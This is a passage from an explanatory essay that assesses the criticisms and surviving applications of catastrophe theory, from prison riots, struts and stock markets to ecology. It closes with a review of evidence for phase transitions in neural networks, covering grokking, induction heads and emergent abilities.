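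Stewart also answered the charge that simpler tools existed. Most of the tools social scientists used were linear, and these can miss an exact relationship. His example pairs the x values −5, −4, −3, 0, 3, 4 and 5 with the y values 0, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 0. The correlation is zero, although every point lies on the semicircle y = √(25 − x²). A researcher who suspects a curve can transform the variables and recover the relationship, but only if each x has a single y. With a cusp, readings taken under the same controls can cluster around two values, and a regression line would pass between them, where the system never settles. Stewart was right that linear methods were inadequate for such data, but researchers didn't necessarily need catastrophe theory, since the bell curves above handle two peaks without it.

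### Systems without a potential

Thom's theorem requires the system to settle into a minimum of a potential. Rosser lists the frequent lack of a potential among the critics' most important points. Yves Balasko, an economist who had applied the theory to markets, later sided with the critics because economic models rarely met this condition.

How much the lack matters depends on the number of behaviour variables. With only one, x, changing at a rate f(x), a potential always exists, because V can be minus the integral of f. With two variables, x and y, a potential exists only if the effect of y on the rate of change of x equals the effect of x on the rate of change of y. Very few biological or social systems give us reason to expect this equality. More foxes mean fewer rabbits, for example, while more rabbits mean more foxes, so the two effects have opposite signs.

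Without a potential, a system can do things that appear nowhere on Thom's list. Consider the pair of equations

dx/dt = μx − y + x(r² − r⁴)

dy/dt = x + μy + y(r² − r⁴)

where r² = x² + y² and μ is the control. If μ rises slowly from −1, the system rests at r = 0 until μ reaches 0. It then spirals outwards and settles into a cycle of radius 1. If μ falls again, the cycle continues until μ = −0.25, where its radius has shrunk to about 0.71, and then the system spirals back to rest. An observer who recorded only the size of the swings would find a sudden jump, hysteresis, two peaks and an inaccessible range between them. Those are four of Zeeman's five signs of a cusp, in a system with a single control and only one resting state.

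So a modeller who has seen some of the signs but has no potential cannot use the theorem to justify drawing a cusp. The critics were right about that, and many applications had no other justification. The objection is less damaging to the cusp itself. A resting state can lose stability because recovery from one kind of disturbance slows to nothing while every other kind still dies away quickly. Near that point, the whole system provably behaves like one with a single variable, whether or not it began with a potential, so folds and cusps are again natural to expect. A modeller therefore needs some evidence that stability fails in this way, and not through a growing oscillation as in the equations above.

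Some applications did meet the conditions. Rosser singles out Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann's work on regional trade as meeting all of them, but it appeared between 1979 and 1985, too late for defenders to cite in the argument of 1977.

### Time as a control

Thom had counted time among the controls of a developing embryo. John Guckenheimer, an American mathematician who worked on dynamical systems, raised the difficulty with treating time this way in his 1973 review of Thom's book, and Sussmann and Zahler repeated it.

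Part of the difficulty is that a control variable has to change slowly enough for the system to keep up, and nobody can slow time down. Suppose a trough moves sideways at speed c, and the system closes any gap between itself and the bottom of the trough at a rate of k times the gap. The system then trails by a distance c/k. This lag is negligible while k is large, but k falls to zero as the trough approaches the fold line, so the lag grows just where the theory is supposed to describe the jump. The system overshoots the fold line before jumping, by an amount proportional to the two-thirds power of the speed, so sweeping eight times more slowly only cuts the overshoot to a quarter.

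The coordinate changes in Thom's theorem cause another problem, because they may mix time with space. Let s be a cell's position along a strip of tissue and t the embryo's age, counted from some convenient moment, and suppose every cell occupies the deepest trough of the cusp formula. If a = s and b = t, a border appears at s = 0 when t = 0, and the cells on either side of it grow steadily more different. If a = t and b = s, all the cells with positive s switch together at t = 0, while those with negative s change gradually. An embryologist would regard these as different events, but under the theorem they are the same cusp, because exchanging the axes is a permitted change of coordinates.

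Thom later replied that the cusp may sit inside a larger system that includes time. The controls then span a larger space, and the embryo's actual history is a path through it. The jump survives small disturbances if this path is transverse to the fold line, meaning that it crosses the line at an angle. With b = 3, the fold lies at a = 2. A path such as a = t crosses it, and a small disturbance only makes the jump slightly earlier or later. The path a = 2 − t² only touches the fold, so raising it by 0.1 makes the system jump and lowering it by 0.1 prevents the jump.

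This is a good mathematical answer, and others built on the idea. Stewart's 1983 survey includes "spacetime catastrophes" among the theory's extensions over the previous decade. The answer is less convincing as a defence of particular models, because someone who doesn't know the larger system can't check whether the path crosses the fold or only grazes it. The objection about time exposed a gap in Thom's biology that mathematicians could repair in principle. It didn't apply to the war model or the dog model, since neither used time as a control.

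### The Gartree prison study

Zeeman's model of prison riots was one of the few social applications that used data. He developed it with C. S. Hall, P. J. Harrison, G. H. Marriage and P. H. Shapland. A short paper, *Prison disturbances* (1976), appeared in the proceedings of an April 1975 conference in Seattle. The London Mathematical Society's *Sir Christopher Zeeman Archive* lists a version by all five in the *British Journal of Criminology* for July 1977, so it reached criminologists at the height of the controversy.

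The behaviour variable was disorder in the prison. Tension was the normal factor and alienation the splitting factor. When prisoners are not very alienated, disorder should rise and fall gradually with tension. When they are very alienated, the prison should stay quiet while tension builds, erupt suddenly, and remain disorderly for some time after tension has eased. Many people who have worked in prisons would probably find this plausible.

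The data came from Gartree, an English prison, in 1972. According to Rosser, the researchers used the prison's records to measure the two controls, alienation as "punishment plus segregation" and tension as "sickness plus governor's applications plus welfare visits". A governor's application is a prisoner's request to see the governor. The researchers plotted the points and claimed to find two cusp surfaces in the scatter. Critics objected that the variables were arbitrary and the statistical methods improper. Rosser defends the theory in general but thinks most of this criticism was valid.

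The measure of tension gives equal weight to sickness, applications and welfare visits, so a prisoner with influenza adds as much to it as a prisoner with a grievance. Suppose that one week brings 30 cases of sickness, 10 applications and 10 welfare visits, and another brings 10 cases of sickness, 30 applications and 10 visits. Both weeks score 50. If applications in fact indicate twice as much tension as the other two, the scores should have been 60 and 80. Changing the units can't correct this. The theorem allows any smooth stretching of the control axes, but no stretching can separate two weeks that the sum has put at the same point.

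The measure of alienation has a different fault. Prison staff punish and segregate prisoners because of disorder, so a high score may reflect disturbances that have just taken place, whereas a control variable is supposed to be set from outside. Over several months, such a score would tend to be high around riots even if alienation played no part in causing them.

Using two cusps also weakens the result. To place one cusp on a plane without skewing it, a researcher has to choose four numbers: the two coordinates of its tip, its direction and how quickly it widens. Two cusps therefore require eight numbers, but one prison can provide only a few serious disturbances in a year to test them against.

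Stewart defended the theory against the general charge of bad measurement. He conceded that some models in the literature made no serious attempt to define or measure their variables, but argued that this was the modelers' choice. He added that social scientists have trouble with measurement whatever mathematics they use, and that physicists couldn't deal successfully with heat and temperature until the 19th century. He was right on these points, so the Gartree case is evidence against one study rather than against the cusp.

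Stewart also answered the complaint that aggression in Zeeman's dog is too complicated for a single variable to measure. He replied that the reduction to one variable is a result of the theorem, not an assumption about dogs, and that almost any randomly chosen combination of the dog's many variables would show the jump. The complaint was weak, at least for systems that satisfy the theorem's conditions.

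But the theorem does not reduce the number of controls. The doubtful step at Gartree was to compress everything that might disturb a prison into two scores. Stewart saw this problem clearly, writing that a physicist can purify copper and hold its temperature constant to discover Ohm's law, but "no one has yet been ..." F. Craig Johnson and R. C. Lacher, who edited the Navy report, recommended funding new social applications only if the applicants named their variables in advance and explained which ones they would measure and how. By setting those conditions, they conceded much of what the critics had said about measurement.

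### Whether some surface always fits

Sussmann and Zahler also argued that because one can fit a surface to any set of points, a local estimate can never verify a global shape. Rosser replies that this argument would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear model in economics. Some people reject all statistical modelling in economics, but that includes linear models, so he sees no special problem for catastrophe theory.

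The objection combines two claims, and Rosser's reply works better against the first. It is trivially true that a sufficiently flexible surface will pass through any collection of points. For that reason researchers limit the number of adjustable quantities and test the fitted surface on data they did not use to fit it. Someone could fit a cusp to one prison and then see whether it predicts the riots in another. If it fails there, the ease of the first fit is no protection. (Loren Cobb was already working on statistical methods for cusps in 1978, and Rosser finds it striking that few of the critics seemed aware of them.)

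The second claim, about extrapolation, is stronger. The cusp formula with b = −1 gives x³ + x = a. For values of a between −0.2 and 0.2, its solution differs by less than 0.001 from the unrelated formula x = a/(1 + a²), so no realistic measurement in that range could distinguish them. At a = 2, however, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.4. A researcher who has observed a prison only in quiet months has a similar problem, because the smooth part of a cusp looks like many other surfaces and contains no sign of the fold.

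As Rosser says, every nonlinear model has this weakness, but users of catastrophe theory had Thom's theorem, which seemed to fill in the missing part of the surface. The theorem holds only near the point where it is applied, so it does not support a fold drawn far from the data. Sussmann and Zahler were wrong to conclude that data can never support a cusp, but they had good reason to distrust one that extended far beyond the data.

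### The quarrel in the journals

The defenders replied quickly. *Science* printed four letters responding to Kolata's article, including one from Deakin. *Nature* printed replies to Zahler and Sussmann from Zeeman, Stewart and the optical physicist Michael Berry, among others, and a separate letter from Thom. Guckenheimer also wrote to *Nature* to defend the theory, although he had criticised Thom's book four years earlier. In 1978 he published an overview, "The Catastrophe Controversy", which Rosser counts among the more balanced accounts.

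Many of the replies concerned accuracy. Poston wrote that the letters in *Nature* had pointed out "many errors, misquotations etc." in the critics' article, and that Zahler's 1978 answer contained some new ones. He objected specifically to the critics' treatment of J. J. Kozak and C. J. Benham, who had used catastrophe theory to describe denaturation, the process in which a protein loses its folded shape. Their work appeared in three parts, in 1974, 1976 and 1977. According to Poston, the critics wrote about the first part without knowing of the other two, which had already answered every objection that did not depend on misrepresentation.

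Poston had a stake in the outcome, having co-written a textbook on the subject. Still, if he was right about the proteins, the critics were careless with one of the more promising biological applications, in a field where researchers could draw on molecular physics. Correcting that mistake would not strengthen the war model, whose variables had no comparable basis, or the scores at Gartree.

Other objections were weak. The critics complained that some of the theory's important papers were first published in conference proceedings without peer review. Rosser says this looked serious at the time but looks petty in retrospect, and it has no bearing on whether the papers were correct. The tone was sometimes low on both sides. In 1979 a satire of Sussmann and Zahler's work appeared under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

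Smale's (1978) review of Zeeman's selected papers in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* was harder for defenders to dismiss. Smale had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s, and Rosser reports that he later encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study the theory. Yet he thought that catastrophe theory had limited substance and great pretensions, and that its advocates had misled both mathematicians and the public about its power to solve problems in the natural and social sciences. Stewart answered five years later that people believed in a universal classification of sudden changes because they had misread articles written for laymen. This answer is too generous to those articles, since Zeeman's own had made almost exactly that claim.

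## The defence of catastrophe theory after the backlash

Zahler and Sussmann accepted catastrophe theory where known physical laws supply the potential, so its defenders had their strongest case in mechanics and optics. In his 1983 survey, Stewart wrote that physicists deduce a catastrophe from an established theory, while social scientists observe some behaviour and guess that a catastrophe lies behind it. He called the physicists' methods "successful and sound" and most of the social models speculative. The buckling of a strut is an example of a catastrophe deduced from established theory.

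### A strut that buckles

Two rigid rods, each 20 cm long, lie end to end in a straight line. A sprung hinge joins them and resists bending. A force P pushes the outer ends towards each other, and a force f presses down on the hinge. If the hinge rises so that each rod tilts by an angle θ, the energy is

V = 2kθ² − 2PL(1 − cos θ) + fL sin θ

where k is the stiffness of the spring and L the length of a rod. The first term is the energy stored in the spring, which bends through 2θ. The second is the work done by the compressing force as the ends come together, and the third is the work needed to lift the hinge against f.

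For small angles, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2 − θ⁴/24, and sin θ is close to θ. Putting these into V and dividing by PL/3, which doesn't move the troughs, gives the cusp formula with x = θ and

b = 6(1 − P₀/P), a = −3f/P, where P₀ = 2k/L

Compression is therefore the splitting factor, and the downward load divided by the compression is the normal factor. If k is 10 newton-metres per radian, P₀ is 100 newtons. With no downward load, the strut stays straight below P₀ and bends up or down above it. Euler found the corresponding critical load for a continuous rod in 1757 (*Euler Buckling*, 2018).

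The table gives the downward load that makes an upward-bent strut snap down, first from the cusp formula and then from the full expression for V.

| Compression | Tilt before loading | Snapping load, cusp formula | Snapping load, full expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 N | 14° | 0.188 N | 0.190 N |
| 104 N | 28° | 1.48 N | 1.54 N |
| 150 N | 86° | 54 N | 110 N |

These predictions are in newtons, so an experimenter could easily refute them. They also show that the cusp formula is accurate only locally. It is accurate to about 1% just above the critical load, but gives only half the right answer at 150 N. Engineers who need the rest of the surface have to compute it from the mechanics. Sewell (1977), in *Some Global Equilibrium Surfaces*, did this for models of arches, struts and shells, and showed how each surface was related to the local cusp.

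Euler managed without Thom's theorem, and the calculation above uses only ordinary calculus, but the theorem is useful for imperfect struts. Suppose the spring is slightly bent, so that it is relaxed when each rod tilts upward by one degree. This adds about 0.1 to a, and at 100 N, where a perfect strut would still be straight, the rods already tilt by 27°. The imperfect strut bends further as the compression rises and never buckles suddenly. The theorem guarantees that any sufficiently small fault, such as a bent spring or an off-centre load, only changes the strut's path across the same map of a and b, so an engineer doesn't need a new theory for each one.

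Thom's version still allowed coordinate changes that mix the controls, which is inconvenient when an engineer raises the compression while the rod's crookedness stays fixed. According to Cipra's *The Rise, Fall, and Legacy of Catastrophe Theory* (2010), the mathematician Martin Golubitsky later worked with David Schaeffer and Stewart on a version that keeps one "distinguished" control separate from the others. *Euler Buckling* refines Golubitsky and Schaeffer's treatment of the rod. *Lyapunov-Schmidt bifurcation analysis of a supported compressible elastic beam* (2025) derives the equations for a beam on a soft foundation by minimising its energy, then reduces them to a standard form at each buckling point, a method still in use almost fifty years after the controversy. The foundation raises the critical load.

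### Light and ships

The potential for a caustic comes from Fermat's principle, that light follows a path whose travel time hardly changes if the path is altered slightly. Robbin starts with a curved wave front, which light leaves at right angles, and a point some way in front of it. The potential V is the distance from that point to a place u on the front. A ray reaches the point from every u where the slope of V is zero. The two coordinates of the point are the controls, and u is the behaviour variable. Near the tip of a caustic, points inside the cusp receive three rays and points outside receive one. Two rays merge at the boundary, where the concentrated light forms a bright line.

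Zeeman pointed out that this example has no dynamic, because minima and maxima are equally important for light. Nothing settles into a minimum, so there is no hysteresis. The brightness changes abruptly from one place to the next, and the theorem describes the shape of the boundary.

Zeeman also wrote about the stability of ships, where the same geometry applies. As a hull tilts, the centre of the water it displaces moves along a curve fixed in the hull. The vertical line through the centre of the displaced water is at right angles to this curve, and the ship can rest only if its centre of gravity lies on that line. Each resting angle therefore corresponds to a line that passes through the centre of gravity and meets the curve at right angles, just as the rays met the wave front. The height of the centre of gravity is the splitting factor and its sideways position is the normal factor.

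Naval architects already knew the tip of the cusp as the metacentre. In a hull with vertical sides, the metacentre might lie 4 m above the centre of the displaced water. If the crew load cargo so high that the centre of gravity is 5 cm above the metacentre, the ship cannot float upright and leans about 9° to one side. If they then try to correct the lean by moving cargo towards the higher side, the ship eventually rolls over and leans to that side instead.

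### The stock exchange model

Zeeman's 1974 model of stock exchanges is a harder case, because no physical law tells traders what to do. It has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists know what a share is worth, buying when it is cheaper and selling when it is dearer. Chartists follow trends, so they buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In the account given by Rosser, the behaviour variable J is the rate of change of prices, the normal factor F is the fundamentalists' excess demand (what they want to buy minus what they want to sell), and the splitting factor C is the chartists' excess demand. With suitable units, the cusp equation becomes

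J³ − CJ − F = 0

Suppose prices are rising and F slowly falls. More speculation (a higher C) delays the crash and makes it larger. If C is 0.75, prices keep rising until F reaches −0.25, when J drops from 0.5 to −1. If C is 3, they keep rising until F reaches −2, when J drops from 1 to −2.

Zeeman also explained why markets crash but rarely rise as suddenly. Falling prices discourage speculators, so their share of the market (C) decreases until the market has only one possible state. Cheap shares then attract long-term investors, and prices recover smoothly.

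Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because its chartists lacked *rational expectations*. Under this economic assumption, people forecast with all the available information and make no systematic mistakes. Someone who buys a share only because it rose yesterday does not fit that description. Rosser observes that enthusiasm for rational expectations was near its peak in 1977, particularly among financial economists.

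The objection looks weak in hindsight. In 1986 Fischer Black, in his presidential address to the American Finance Association, suggested that markets might contain "noise traders", who mistake meaningless price movements for information. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones average fell by 22%. Models with several kinds of trader later became common, and Rosser reports that papers on them increasingly cite Zeeman. Rosser calls the objection "silly", which is fair, since a theory of crashes cannot exclude trend-followers just because they are irrational.

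Yet the crash of 1987 supports the existence of trend-followers much better than it supports a cusp. In the equation above, J is positive everywhere on the upper sheet when C is positive, so prices should still be rising immediately before the crash. But the market peaked in August 1987 and declined gradually until October. Rosser noticed this difficulty. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had found a similar "period of distress" in many bubbles, and in 1997 Rosser extended the model to a butterfly to accommodate it. The butterfly model may be right, but it has two more controls than a cusp, so it can fit many more histories. Barunik (2009) fitted a cusp with random disturbances to American data and found that it described the 1987 crash better than the alternatives, but not the crash of September 2001.

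Rosser acknowledges that it is odd to use the rate of change of prices, J, as the behaviour variable. When J jumps, the price starts to fall steadily and keeps falling until the controls change. A 22% drop in one day looks more like a jump in the price itself.

The definition of C is also a problem. In a falling market chartists want to sell, so C, their excess demand, should be negative. But when C is negative, the equation has only one resting state for each F, so the model has no separate bear market. In *Scientific American*, Zeeman tentatively offered a better splitting factor, the amount of stock held by speculators relative to the amount held by long-term investors.

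The economist Roy Weintraub objected in 1983 that chartists would need upward-sloping demand curves, and cited George Stigler's 1948 claim that nobody had ever found one. Rosser replies that a chartist's whole demand curve shifts outwards as prices rise, which does not require an upward slope. His reply seems correct. Robbin raises more practical concerns about what to measure and how the market would adjust to any prediction. If traders believed a forecast that prices would crash next month, they would sell now.

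Zeeman deserves credit for proposing early that a market's stability depends on the balance between two kinds of trader. But he assumed the cusp rather than deriving it, and later economists have mostly modelled the two kinds of trader without it.

### Survival under other names

Jones introduced catastrophe theory to ecologists in 1975 with the spruce budworm, an insect that periodically strips the forests of eastern Canada. He first guessed at a folded surface from a brief description of the system, then found the same basic structure in a detailed computer simulation that had no prior connection with catastrophe theory. This was a useful check, although it compared one model with another rather than with a real forest.

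In 1978 Jones, Donald Ludwig and C. S. Holling published a simpler model. Its resting states, apart from extinction, satisfy

r(1 − x/q) = x/(1 + x²)

Here x is the number of budworms, r their growth rate and q the number the foliage could support, all in scaled units. The left side is each insect's contribution to growth, and the right side is its risk of being eaten. Birds pay little attention to budworms when the insects are rare, and can eat only a limited number when they are common.

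If q is 10, the population stays low until r reaches 0.56, then jumps from about 1.1 to 7.7. Because r rises as the trees grow, an outbreak comes when the forest is mature. The insects then destroy foliage, which lowers r, but the outbreak continues until r falls to 0.38, when the population drops from about 4.8 to 0.4. If q is below about 5.2, there is no jump at any value of r. The model has the folds, hysteresis and cusp of Zeeman's dog, but here they follow from assumptions about feeding and growth that a biologist can check separately, and they can be found without Thom's theorem.

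Holling had already written of disturbances that "flip" an ecosystem from one equilibrium region to another, and similar models later spread to fisheries and lakes. Rosser's favourite example is Carl Walters's 1986 fold model of Great Lakes trout, which Walters used to look for the largest catch that would avoid a collapse. Rosser thinks this refutes the claim that catastrophe theory had no practical application. The model did have a practical purpose, but Rosser doesn't report whether fishery managers followed the advice or what happened to the trout.

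Some ecologists have kept the original vocabulary. *Cusps and butterflies* describes marine systems with two stable states as cusps and those with three as butterflies, and discusses coral reefs and rocky shores as possible examples. It also compares how useful nine signs of a catastrophe are to experimenters, the kind of work Zeeman had asked for.

Economists were more inclined to drop the name, though Hal Varian used it openly in 1979 for a model of business cycles. In his model, national income adjusts quickly and the capital stock adjusts slowly. At some levels of capital, saving and investment can balance at either a high or a low income, so a gradual change in capital can make income fall suddenly. Varian made wealth the splitting factor, which let him distinguish short recessions from long depressions.

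By contrast, a 2003 paper by Florian Wagener on the economics of a polluted lake never mentions catastrophe theory. Wagener looked for the point dividing starting conditions that lead to different long-run outcomes. Rosser points out that Wagener's sufficient condition for such a point is a type of cusp described in Thom's 1972 book.

Rosser also treats the many economic models with multiple equilibria as close relatives of catastrophe theory. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that Thom or Zeeman influenced the models. Rosser himself notes that economists had known about multiple equilibria since the 19th century, citing work by Hans von Mangoldt from 1863 and Léon Walras from 1874. Economists would probably have many of these models even if catastrophe theory had never existed. Wagener's lake is better evidence that the theory survived, because the condition can be traced to a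 particular result in Thom's book.

### Thom's concession

Thom gave up the claim to practical success early. In 1983 he wrote that the main criticism, of the models' "pragmatic inadequacy", was "in essence well founded". But he continued to defend catastrophe theory as a qualitative way of understanding reality. He attacked the critics' standard of success as "neo-positive epistemology", apparently meaning the view that a theory is valuable only for what it lets people measure and predict.

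Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, took this defence further. He conceded that the theory's practical results were limited, but argued that it should also be judged by its philosophical implications. He saw it as a sign of a more theoretical kind of science to come, concerned with understanding reality rather than acting on it, and thought the theory could be considered the modern philosophy of nature.

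People sometimes understand things they can't control or predict. Someone who knows the cusp can see why a small push has no effect on one strut and collapses another, without being able to calculate the load. But the theory's best examples don't support Boutot's contrast between understanding and practical power. An engineer can use the same potential that explains why a strut snaps to calculate the force needed to snap it. Someone who understands the stock exchange in a similar way should at least be able to say which observations would count against their explanation. Boutot's argument defends Thom's philosophical project, but it gives no reason to believe a particular cusp model of a prison or a market.

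### What the backlash cost

Rosser believes that scholars overreacted. He wrote in 2003 that no ambitious junior economist would dare to mention catastrophe theory except in ridicule or a remote footnote, and that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned it in the previous decade. He had published catastrophe models himself and was well placed to judge, but he gave no counts. Counting mentions of the name would also overstate the decline, because it would miss papers like Wagener's.

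The dates in Rosser's own survey suggest that economists abandoned the theory slowly. More than half of the applications he lists appeared after 1977, including Varian's and most of the regional models. He chose them as examples, so they can't establish a trend, but they rule out a sudden end. Researchers have also kept citing Zeeman's *On the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges*. The online list of works citing it includes items from 2015, 2019 and 2023. Those citations show that people remember the paper, though some people probably value its distinction between two kinds of trader more than its use of the cusp.

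In their 1983 Navy report, Johnson and Lacher wrote that the National Science Foundation was still supporting competent researchers in the general mathematical theory and would probably continue to do so, so they saw little need for Navy money there. They recommended five to ten years of support for statistical methods and three to five for applied social projects that met strict conditions, but wanted research on organisational effectiveness to wait until the theory had proved useful elsewhere in social science. Their recommendations show caution about the applications, but they are not a record of grants, and without figures from before 1977 they don't show whether funding for the applications fell.

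There is even less evidence about careers. Golubitsky became president of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, which invited him to give a prize lecture in 2009 on work that partly grew out of catastrophe theory. The backlash clearly didn't ruin every mathematician in the field, but he was a successful mathematician working on the part of it that the critics had mostly left alone. A young sociologist who abandoned a cusp model in 1979 would have left no comparable record, so Rosser's remark about junior scholars could be true even though nobody has documented it.

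The most plausible harm from the backlash is that social scientists lost interest in catastrophe theory just as better methods for testing their models were becoming available. In 1986 Edwin Fischer and Werner Jammernegg applied Cobb's statistical methods to American inflation between 1957 and 1983, and placed the tip of a cusp where unemployment and expected inflation were both about 7%. Rosser describes their study as one of the few attempts to estimate a catastrophe model in economics.

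## The case that AI systems undergo phase transitions

Researchers who study neural networks also report sudden changes, which they call phase transitions, a term from physics rather than from Thom. Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, gave the general argument for expecting such changes in machine learning (ML). He began with "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that adding more of the same thing can produce behaviour of a new kind. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed densely produces a nuclear reaction. Population growth had a more gradual effect: nearly everyone in a small population had to farm, while a large one could support specialists. Steinhardt called both kinds of change *emergence*, and used *phase transition* only for the sharp ones.

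Steinhardt gave four main examples from AI, with approximate dates. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from data at all (1995). A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Faster hardware then made deep networks practical (2015). The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform tasks after seeing a few examples in their input, although nobody had trained them to do so (2020). In grokking, a network's accuracy on unseen examples rises long after it has fitted its training examples (2021). Steinhardt argued that ML researchers, most of whom forecast by extending trends, should expect trends to break, because the growing frequency of surprises is itself a trend.

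Four dates are weak evidence for that last step. Steinhardt acknowledged that he had probably favoured recent and striking cases, though he offered to bet on more of them. He also called all four "phase transitions", but cheap storage doesn't fit his own definition because it changed a research field over many years. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the dates. If networks have already changed in kind as they grew, it isn't safe to assume that the next one will only be a better version of the last.

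Three papers from 2022 supplied much of the evidence for sharp changes. The models they studied are now several generations old, so the figures below are historical.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables. One table gave the result of dividing one number by another modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which the count returns to 0 after 96. The network was a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, with about 400,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the other half. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out the relations between numbers from the entries alone, much as one solves a Sudoku.

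In the most dramatic run, the network was almost perfect on its training half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it stayed close to chance (about 1%) until around 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only near a million. The researchers wrote that accuracy "suddenly" begins to rise in such cases and called the effect "grokking", not a phase transition. Others made that connection later, as in "Grokking as dimensional phase transition in neural networks", a paper cited by *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026).

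The delay in this run is more remarkable than the speed of the rise. The rise from 100,000 steps to a million looks steep on a logarithmic axis, but it takes up 90% of the run. The researchers also chose settings that emphasised how late the improvement could come. They left out *weight decay*, a rule that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. In another of their tasks, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the alternatives.

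A second experiment came closer to a physicist's method by varying a control, the share of the table used for training. On a table of rearrangements of five objects, networks trained on less data still reached 100% but took much longer. Between shares of 25% and 30%, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training take five to eight times as long. Physical systems also tend to settle slowly near a transition, which gives the analogy some support. The result does not locate a threshold, because a network that fails within a fixed number of steps might succeed with more.

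*Omnigrok* (2022) extended the finding to images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual set-up. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that grokking still appears almost exclusively in narrow tasks, although general-purpose language models have shown similar behaviour. They add that no study has shown that the numerical results carry over to the training of large language models. Grokking is therefore good evidence that a network can change how it solves a problem long after its training score has stopped improving, but weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial models.

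### Induction heads

The second observation came from language models trained on ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *attention heads* are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* continues a repeated pattern. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

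The researchers saved snapshots of each model during training. To measure how much a long stretch of earlier text helped the model, they subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The difference between the two losses was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. This means that the probability given to the correct token was typically at most 16% higher for the later token before the change, and about 50% higher after it. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covered perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models.

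The final value was about the same in a tiny two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. One-layer models never made the jump, as expected if induction heads cause it, because an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. The models' mistakes also fit this explanation. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing repeated names but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

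The best evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers changed the network's design so that each head could combine information about a token with information about the token before it. This made a single layer enough to form an induction head. One-layer models then made the jump, and deeper models made it earlier. These results make coincidence an unlikely explanation, at least for small models. Zeeman's colleagues at Gartree could not run a similar experiment, because they could not change one part of the prison and repeat the year.

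Olsson and colleagues called the event a "phase change", "perhaps analogous to" ice melting. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that could have caused it. They acknowledged that their evidence was weaker for the large models, because they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 of each small model, and had not tested the large models by removing individual heads.

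Later work supports the finding but complicates the term "phase transition". Barez and colleagues report that Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found several kinds of attention head specialising in the same period of training. They also report that van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages across training runs with different random starting settings, with some exceptions. But a model's abilities may change suddenly even if none of its parts do. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), many heads developed gradually, and the sharp change came from adding their contributions together.

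### Abilities that appear with scale

The third observation comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered published results from several families of language models and plotted scores on each task against the computation used in training. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The table gives some of the scales at which the paper reported that abilities first appeared.

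| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering test questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering misleading questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Recognising whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

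On such tasks, scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. Wei and colleagues called this a "phase transition", which they described as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. They adapted their definition of emergence from Steinhardt's, but dropped his distinction between sharp and gradual changes and emphasized surprise instead.

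The task in the last row of the table shows why surprise matters. GPT-3 failed the task even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded without the major redesign they had proposed, so GPT-3's failure did not reflect a limit of that kind of model.

The same example is much weaker evidence of a sharp change. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the computation. With no model in between, a steady climb would look the same as a jump. Wei and colleagues also warned that a threshold may move when training data improves, and that scoring only exact answers may hide gradual progress. Critics later developed the second warning into their main objection. On six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still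 near chance.

According to Barez and colleagues, the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. They cite research published between 2024 and 2026 that found sharp changes in measures that can vary smoothly, in the losses on single examples, and inside the networks. For instance, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped training examples whose losses fell together and found concepts that a model learned abruptly with no visible jump in its overall loss. This finding is about changes during training, so it supports the argument from grokking and induction heads more directly than the claim about model size.

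Other work has made the surprises that Wei and colleagues reported somewhat more predictable. Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on a target task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than before. They used how far the threshold moved as they added data to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. In *Appendix*, a later post in the same series, Steinhardt had proposed watching whether researchers would find, within five years, robust regularities that survived repeated phase transitions. Snell and colleagues' rule is the kind of regularity he had in mind, although its fourfold range is smaller than the tenfold gap between the two PaLM models.

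### What the vocabulary is for

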